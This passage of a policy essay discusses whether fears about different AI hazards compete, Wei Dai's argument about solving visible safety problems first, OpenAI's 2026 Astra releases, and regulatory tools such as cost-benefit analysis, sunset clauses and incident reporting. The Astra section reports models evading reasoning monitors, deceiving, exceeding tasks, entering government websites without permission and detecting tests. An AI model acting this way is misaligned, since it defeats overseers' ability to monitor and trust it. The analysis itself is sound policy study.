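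Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigning for rules that prevent catastrophe. They recommend starting with jobs and children because they think public pressure on those subjects could produce safety testing, audits and liability rules that also cover larger dangers. They deliberately appeal to the availability heuristic, arguing that vivid stories of present harm help raise the salience of AI "regardless of how common they may be". This makes them availability entrepreneurs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense, though sincere and unusually open about it. Their earlier surveys had pointed to jobs and relationships, so they tested the messages with an expectation about the result.

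Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches suggest that concern about one AI hazard can increase concern about another. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, which the researchers think was a side effect of interest in the suicide. They caution that search figures are volatile and do not predict lasting political action.

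If few people write to their representatives about extinction, public pressure over it is unlikely to crowd out other AI hazards. Any displacement in legislatures would more likely come from the experts and company heads whom legislators consult. One reason to worry about this, according to an academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, is that books on superintelligence contain such vivid thought experiments that it is "a very easy thing to talk about", whether or not it is the greatest risk.

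### When one concern helps another

Two concerns are complements if more of one tends to increase the other or makes it easier to act on. Many people who work on AI policy think worries about different AI hazards are usually complements, because campaigners with different fears often want the same things from companies, such as testing, disclosure and liability for harm.

The history of AI policy since 2023 mostly supports the view that concern about extinction does not displace concern about existing harms. In May 2023, scientists and company heads issued a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered the safety of the most powerful models as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that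 month that hypothetical dangers were diverting "legislative attention" from existing ones, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, removing both kinds of protection.

The two camps can also unite against a proposal that threatens both. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups, musicians and state officials had opposed the moratorium alongside people who feared catastrophe, because it threatened laws each group wanted.

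California and New York were the only states to pass laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and both also enacted laws on frontier models that year. This is some evidence that the two subjects do not compete strongly for legislative time. If they did, we would expect a state that took up one to be less likely to take up the other. The evidence is weak, though, because both states have large, active legislatures that pass laws on many subjects.

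Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but said publicly in 2025 that this had been a mistake. Narayanan distinguished distraction of individuals from distraction of the groups that influence policy, and thought that neither had happened. In Narayanan's view, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally reluctant to cooperate.

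The summit on AI safety that the British government held in November 2023 may be an exception. Three of its four discussions of risk related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. This division of work is reasonable, but it would count as displacement if those bodies did nothing about those harms.

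Funding also shows little sign of displacement, at least in the first months after the extinction warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. It also renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, raising it from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work mostly about present harms.

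The few grants from 2023 show that funding for this work did not disappear quickly after the warnings. But foundations may have planned these grants before the warnings, and nobody knows what they would have given otherwise. The grants also don't show what has happened to funding since.

Complementary concerns can still produce conflicting remedies. Publishing a model's inner workings helps outsiders check it for bias, but also helps anyone who wants to strip out its safeguards. Alliances can also do political harm. Some people who fear catastrophe believe that their association with campaigns against bias has made some American politicians hostile to anything called AI safety. If they are right, concern about bias has hurt efforts to prevent catastrophe by damaging their reputation, not by drawing attention away from them.

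### Solving the visible problems first

In November 2025, Wei Dai described another way that work on one hazard can worsen another. Dai assumes that leaders hold back an AI system while they can see unsolved safety problems, so solving the visible ones brings its release forward. If other problems are too obscure for leaders to notice, they remain unsolved when the system is released, and researchers have had less time to work on them.

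Suppose researchers need four years to solve a visible problem and six to solve an obscure one, and a company will release its system as soon as it sees no unsolved problem. The public is then exposed to the obscure problem for two years. If extra money lets researchers solve the visible problem in two years, the company releases the system earlier and the exposure lasts four years. If someone instead convinces the company that the obscure problem is real, it waits six years and the public is never exposed. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it, and that work on highly visible problems may have little value or even do harm.

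The conclusion depends on whether the company is willing to wait. If it will release the system after one year whatever happens, the extra money shortens exposure to the visible problem from three years to one and doesn't affect the obscure problem.

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the company would wait. On these figures, and leaving aside any benefit from an earlier release, the extra money does more harm than good if a year of the obscure problem is more than nine times as bad as a year of the visible one. That could easily be true if the obscure problem might lead to a loss of human control and the visible one is a chatbot that insults people. Dai's argument can therefore hold even if its premise is quite doubtful, provided the obscure problems are very serious.

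Many of the people who replied to Dai doubted the premise. One pointed out that in July 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophe. Several asked for examples of obscure problems, which are hard to give because the problems that are easy to explain tend not to be very obscure.

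Other commenters distrusted the form of the argument, because people could oppose almost any improvement by predicting that others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that people who make AI more capable could defend their work in the same way as these commenters, by insisting that progress is good and leaving the consequences to others.

Work on visible problems may also teach researchers what they need to know about the obscure ones. Making today's models follow instructions, for example, may be necessary practice for controlling much more capable ones. Dai acknowledged a version of this objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But one commenter feared that some work on visible problems makes the obscure ones worse. If developers train a model on people's approval, it may learn to look well behaved whether or not it is. This concern applies regardless of when leaders choose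 to release a model.

Passing a law on one AI hazard could also displace concern about others, because legislators who have just passed a chatbot law may feel they have dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about chatbots might achieve only parental controls or content warnings, which "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity".

### The model that OpenAI shelved

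OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a rare test of whether visible problems stop a release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said in early August that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused some internal work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model for this reason before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

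In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mainly when testers instructed them to try, but said Astra was less likely than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions. It released Astra on 3 September, knowing that the monitoring problem was unresolved.

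OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would hold the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

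Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI decided to scrap the model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI did so anyway because of a problem it could see, which is decent evidence for Dai's premise and against the commenters who thought that visible problems never stop a release. But they don't always stop one, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with visible problems in the same month.

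Other companies may not wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Jackson thinks companies that are behind have even stronger reasons to release quickly, and wants governments to decide whether a model is safe enough. If one company delays a release because of a visible problem and its competitors do not, the delay adds little time for work on obscure ones.

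According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while working on the failings. If a later version scored better only because it had learned to recognise a test, the visible problem would have given way to one that is harder to notice.

Concern about one AI hazard could realistically displace concern about another. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

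## Ways to keep rules in proportion to risk

Reformers have proposed a fix for almost every step between a frightening event and a lasting rule. Better incident data would change which hazards people notice. Cost comparisons and expert bodies would slow down officials who feel they have to act, and expiry dates would make it easier to drop a rule once the fear has passed. Several of these ideas are decades old, so there is some evidence on how they work, though little of it concerns AI.

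### Comparing the cost of saving a life

One way to keep alarm in check is to estimate what a proposed rule would cost for each life it saves and compare that with other uses of the money. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

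In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham, both of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, estimated what the country lost through this pattern. They took 185 measures with national figures and asked experts how widely each was used. Heinzerling (2002) reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that, by their estimate, moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures would save another 60,200 lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less.

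Tengs's summary for NCPA, a think tank, gives an example of such a move. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. About 20% of Black newborns went unscreened. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would have given these children another 192 years of life in total. If protection at the plants fell in proportion to spending, about three days of life would have been lost there.

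Graham told Congress that the country was committing "statistical murder", and many people took the 60,000 deaths as a judgment on regulation. Kuran and Sunstein cited them as lives the American government could save. Heinzerling, a law professor, objects that many of the regulations in the study never took effect. The EPA had put only 11 of the study's 90 environmental measures into practice. Another 31 were bans on asbestos products, but the EPA never issued ten of them and a court overturned the other 21. The most expensive measure in the 1995 study, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that no agency had proposed.

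Researchers can reasonably study rules that were never adopted, but a government can redirect money only if someone is already spending it. Tengs said the 1996 study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused, so it must have treated at least 59 of the unadopted environmental rules as partly in force. According to Tengs, the experts had said that some companies adopted such controls voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* (2002), Heinzerling doubts that companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, and complains that Tengs and Graham never revealed which rules they meant.

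Heinzerling also objects to discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Tengs and Graham used a rate of 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. Discounting makes controls on carcinogens look especially poor, because cancer often appears decades after exposure. Over long periods it makes almost any catastrophe look trivial, since at 5% a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

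Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, defends discounting with the standard argument that without it, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later, so it would never spend anything. Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, also defends discounting. Heinzerling answers that saving lives may become more expensive, and that nobody can go back later to keep today's poison out of the water. Much of the disagreement is about the discount rate. At 1%, a year of life 42 years away counts as two-thirds of a year, and a billion deaths in 500 years count as about 7 million.

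These criticisms don't undermine the finding that costs vary hugely, because they also vary hugely among measures that were actually used. Heart transplants, for example, cost $158,000 per year of life, nearly 700 times as much as the sickle cell programme. The figure of 60,200 lives is less certain, although spending that never happened probably explains only part of it. Tengs reports that regulations in force cost $4.11 billion a year, out of $21.4 billion for all 185 measures.

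More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and reallocating money within the EPA would have produced less than 2% of it. The figure is therefore poor evidence that spending on vivid environmental hazards was displacing spending on duller ones. The study is better evidence that Americans were neglecting cheap medical care than that they were regulating pollution too strictly.

Analysts can also apply the method to a single proposal before officials commit to it. Kuran and Sunstein describe a plan to require small children to have their own safety seats on aircraft. Analysts found that the rule would increase deaths overall, because the extra fares would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. This finding helped defeat the plan. The same kind of analysis doesn't always favour less regulation; it strongly supported removing lead from petrol.

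The method is hard to apply to advanced AI because it requires the probability of an accident. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people by a tenth. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard saves 100 lives a year on average, at $1 million each. If it is 1 in a million, each life saved costs $1 billion. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, the cost per year of life is $25,000 in the first case, not much more than the median for medical measures, and $25 million in the second, about nine times the median for controls on toxic substances.

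Analysts can still calculate the break-even probability, meaning how likely the harm must be for the safeguard to justify its cost. For this safeguard, it is about 1 in 13,000 a year if each death prevented is valued at $13 million. Opponents can then argue about whether the risk is that high, which is a narrower question than whether AI is frightening. For harms with many victims, such as fake nude images, ordinary cost comparisons should work reasonably well once somebody collects the data.

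### Giving more power to insulated experts

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), published shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, Stephen Breyer proposed changing who makes regulatory decisions. He argued that the public misjudges risks, Congress responds with badly designed laws, and scientific uncertainty leaves regulators without firm grounds for resisting pressure from either. The poor results then make the public more distrustful, which starts the circle again.

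Zubler (1994), in a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, retells some of Breyer's examples. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, a company had to spend an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat the dirt on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, and no children were eating dirt there. A sewage rule would have saved one life every five years but caused two extra cancer deaths each year by encouraging people to burn the waste.

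Breyer wanted a small group of civil servants, with experience in several agencies, to compare risks across the whole government. *Judge Breyer's Prescription for Risk* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1994) explains that the group could move money from toxic waste to vaccination, for example, and would have some protection from political pressure. Kuran and Sunstein proposed a similar group, or a stronger Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews new regulations. They also wanted a committee in Congress with power over risk budgets, outside scientists to check the evidence for proposed rules, and a website where anyone could look up the best estimate of a risk.

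Expert bodies would come between public alarm and the official response. They could also direct attention to serious hazards that the public ignores. Kuran and Sunstein think that prompt scientific review might have contained the scare over Love Canal. That may be so, but the governor's scientific panel reviewed the evidence there with little effect, which suggests that an expert body has to act early and be trusted as well as be right.

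The proposals provoked strong opposition. At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Peter Montague, in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, argued that the armed forces and private industry had created most of the chemical hazards in question, and that both had employed excellent experts with little public supervision. Williams, in another review titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, faulted Breyer for almost completely ignoring interest groups. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby any body that could move large budgets.

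Breyer had already argued in the book that such a group would make democratic control easier by replacing many obscure decisions with a few clear choices that Congress and the public could follow. Pierce (2023) revived this argument in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*.

Another objection is that people's fears express their values as well as their factual beliefs. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) argues that people judge risks partly by their picture of a good society, so experts who override public fears also override a political view. *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) answers that these cultural influences are a product of limited human reasoning. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) replies that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public thinks.

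Experts can correct a mistaken death toll without overriding anybody's values, but better statistics won't resolve an objection to who profits from a risk. A body that only publishes estimates would correct factual errors and leave value judgments to others, but it would do little to restrain a legislature in a hurry.

Kuran and Sunstein admit that experts can be more overconfident than ordinary people when events are hard to predict. This is a particular problem for AI, because experts disagree widely about the largest dangers and many of the people with the best access to AI systems work for the companies that build them.

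American law has also made it harder to insulate regulators from politics. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and decided that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission at will, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress can no longer protect members of such commissions from dismissal if they exercise executive power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve separately and left one of its governors in office while her case continued.

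Congress could still create an expert commission on AI, but a president who disliked its conclusions could replace its members. The ruling matters less for expanding OIRA, which has always answered to the president. An expanded OIRA might resist a public panic, but it could hardly resist one the president shared.

### Rules that expire or adjust

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to help when officials fear blame for repealing a safety rule, but they may get the same blame for letting one lapse. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

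Sunset clauses can also end rules that have strong opponents. The 1994 ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. An AI safety law with an expiry date might likewise lapse because companies lobbied against renewal, even if the danger had grown.

Under a scheduled review, a rule stays in force, but officials must reconsider it. The results seem to depend heavily on what the law requires them to consider. In January 2011 President Obama told agencies to look for rules they should change, expand or repeal. Heinzerling (2018) reports in *Missing a Teachable Moment* that by August they had planned hundreds of reforms, which the White House said would save at least $10 billion in regulatory costs. That figure doesn't measure how much protection the reforms added or removed.

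The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years and to set them at a level that protects health, without considering the cost. The limit on fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. Despite the five-year deadline, the limit on lead stayed the same from 1978 to 2008.

These two cases suggest that a review focused on costs will tend to loosen rules and one focused on health will tend to tighten them, though they are too few to show how reviews usually turn out. A law meant to correct both rules that are too strict and rules that are too loose would have to require reviewers to consider costs and health.

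A trigger makes a duty depend on a measurement instead of a date. AI companies already use triggers in their own safety policies. OpenAI, for example, had to add safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. A law could work the same way, and lift the duty if later tests showed the danger was smaller than officials had thought. This would fit the hazard better than a rule based on the computing power used to train a model.

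A trigger for safeguards can only be as good as its test. If a law imposed safeguards only after a statistically significant result, a trial the size of the 2026 one with biology novices would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times out of three. A model that detected the test could also perform below its true ability. Officials could use recorded harm as the trigger instead, but then they would act only after people had been hurt, which may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for an engineered plague.

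### Rates, near misses and mandatory reports

Better data would take effect earliest, by changing which hazards the public and officials notice. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that governments can compare reports from different countries. To judge how risky a system is, however, a regulator needs both incident reports and a denominator, such as the number of times people used the system. Often only the company knows that number.

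Suppose a regulator receives these reports in one year:

| | Companion chatbots | Agents that operate computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents | 300 | 30 |
| Uses | 3 billion conversations | 10 million tasks |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.1 | 3 |

Chatbots caused ten times as many incidents as agents, but each use of an agent was 30 times as likely to cause one. The count is the better guide to where harm is happening now, while the rate is more useful for predicting harm as use grows. If people gave agents a billion tasks a year and the rate stayed the same, agents would cause 3,000 incidents a year.

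The choice of denominator can also reverse which system looks riskier. If a conversation lasts five minutes and a task lasts five hours, chatbots cause 1.2 incidents per million hours and agents cause 0.6. A company will prefer the denominator that makes its product look safest, so the regulator should choose one before seeing the results. The regulator also needs to record how serious each incident was, because one stolen database may matter more than a hundred rude replies.

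Counting near misses helps regulators judge hazards that rarely cause disasters. Suppose there is one disaster for every 200 near misses. A regulator who hears of 40 near misses a year should expect a disaster about every five years, while a regulator who counts only disasters has an even chance of seeing none for three and a half years. Nobody knows the ratio until some disasters have happened, but a rise in near misses is still a warning. Even the single stuck valve at Davis-Besse should have been a warning before Three Mile Island.

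People tend not to report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation therefore has pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies might be more open under a similar arrangement, but it would be hard to defend if it also protected reckless companies.

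Mandatory reporting prevents companies from keeping quiet about incidents they find, but how many they find depends on how hard they look. Anthropic found a handful of break-ins by searching hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. A competitor that never searched would have nothing to report and might appear safer. Regulators would need to inspect how companies search for incidents as well as count what they find. They would also have to explain that a jump in reports after a new law takes effect mostly reflects a change in reporting, or the better data could start a scare.

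### Preparing before the accident

Some people who want stronger AI rules have concluded from Three Mile Island that reformers should work out in advance which rules would reduce the danger, and find allies who would help to pass them. Public opinion shifted within days of that accident, although an earlier American reactor accident, in Idaho in 1961, had killed three people and attracted much less attention. Similarly, nobody can be sure which AI accident will move politicians to act. When one does, legislators will have to deal quickly with a technical subject that few of them understand, and may pass ineffective rules.

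One accident is a small basis for a general rule, but the advice is sensible. Superfund also drew on a draft that the EPA had begun before Love Canal became famous. Early preparation leaves time to compare costs and add a review date, which is much harder to do when voters are demanding a law quickly. But a proposal prepared early isn't necessarily good, since an industry group or a campaign with a pet project can prepare one too.

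Some of the same people also suggest releasing realistic fiction about an AI takeover before an AI accident happens, because *The China Syndrome* had primed audiences to fear a meltdown. That would exploit the availability heuristic instead of correcting for it. After a real accident, legislators would be more likely to guard against the fictional one than the one that had just happened.

People who agree on the need to prepare still disagree about whether to seek public attention before an accident. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that attention often makes AI policy worse, because politicians attach prominent AI issues to their existing quarrels over corporate power or the cost of living. The outcome then depends more on those quarrels than on the policy's merits. Leicht's example is a proposal from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt AI development. AI safety advocates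 had helped interest them in the subject, but Leicht thinks the resulting proposal was so incoherent that even its supporters could defend it only as a way to send a message.

Leicht sees a role for public pressure on some issues. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI could never pass without it, and jobs will become a major political issue anyway. On jobs, Leicht recommends giving politicians workable ideas early, such as a general rise in corporate tax instead of a special tax on AI use. Public pressure is also good at blocking proposals, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. It worked this way when the Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

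Leicht thinks frontier safety is different because a badly designed rule could do the opposite of what its supporters want. For example, a heavy-handed limit on releases might lead companies to use their most capable systems only internally, where the public would have less influence over them. Leicht would leave such rules to negotiations between specialists, and would even have both sides spend their political money persuading politicians to talk about something else for a while.

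The opposing view is that companies will spend heavily to prevent regulation, so only public pressure can overcome their resistance. The history of frontier AI laws gives this some support. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act became law without its original ban on releasing dangerous models. But both states eventually passed frontier AI laws, even though warnings about extinction did poorly in tests of which messages move voters. Legislators can evidently pass rules without much public pressure, though the rules so far have been light.

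The choice between a public campaign and quiet negotiation depends on their chances of success and on how much harm a badly drafted law would do. Suppose, for example, that a precise law would do 10 units of good and a badly drafted one 4 units of harm. A campaign has a 60% chance of getting a law passed, and that law is equally likely to be precise or badly drafted, so the campaign is worth 1.8 units on average. Negotiation can produce only the precise law, so it is the better choice if its chance of success is above 18%. That threshold rises to 30% if a badly drafted law would merely be useless, and falls to zero if it would do 10 units of harm, because the campaign would then be worth nothing on average.

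Leicht thinks negotiation has a good chance because advocates of regulation now have money and influence in Washington. Leicht acknowledges that people who expect an AI catastrophe unless something changes may reasonably prefer the gamble.

Another objection is that keeping voters out of a decision this large is undemocratic. Leicht finds this troubling but replies that elected officials are entitled to try a solution first and let the public judge their record. That fairly describes representative government, but the argument is harder to accept when companies and campaigners are paying to keep the subject out of elections.

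The two strategies also depend on each other. Leicht warns companies that if they refuse to compromise, their opponents will turn to the public and the eventual law will be much harsher. That threat is one of the companies' main reasons to negotiate, and it would be much weaker if everyone who wanted regulation agreed to stay quiet.
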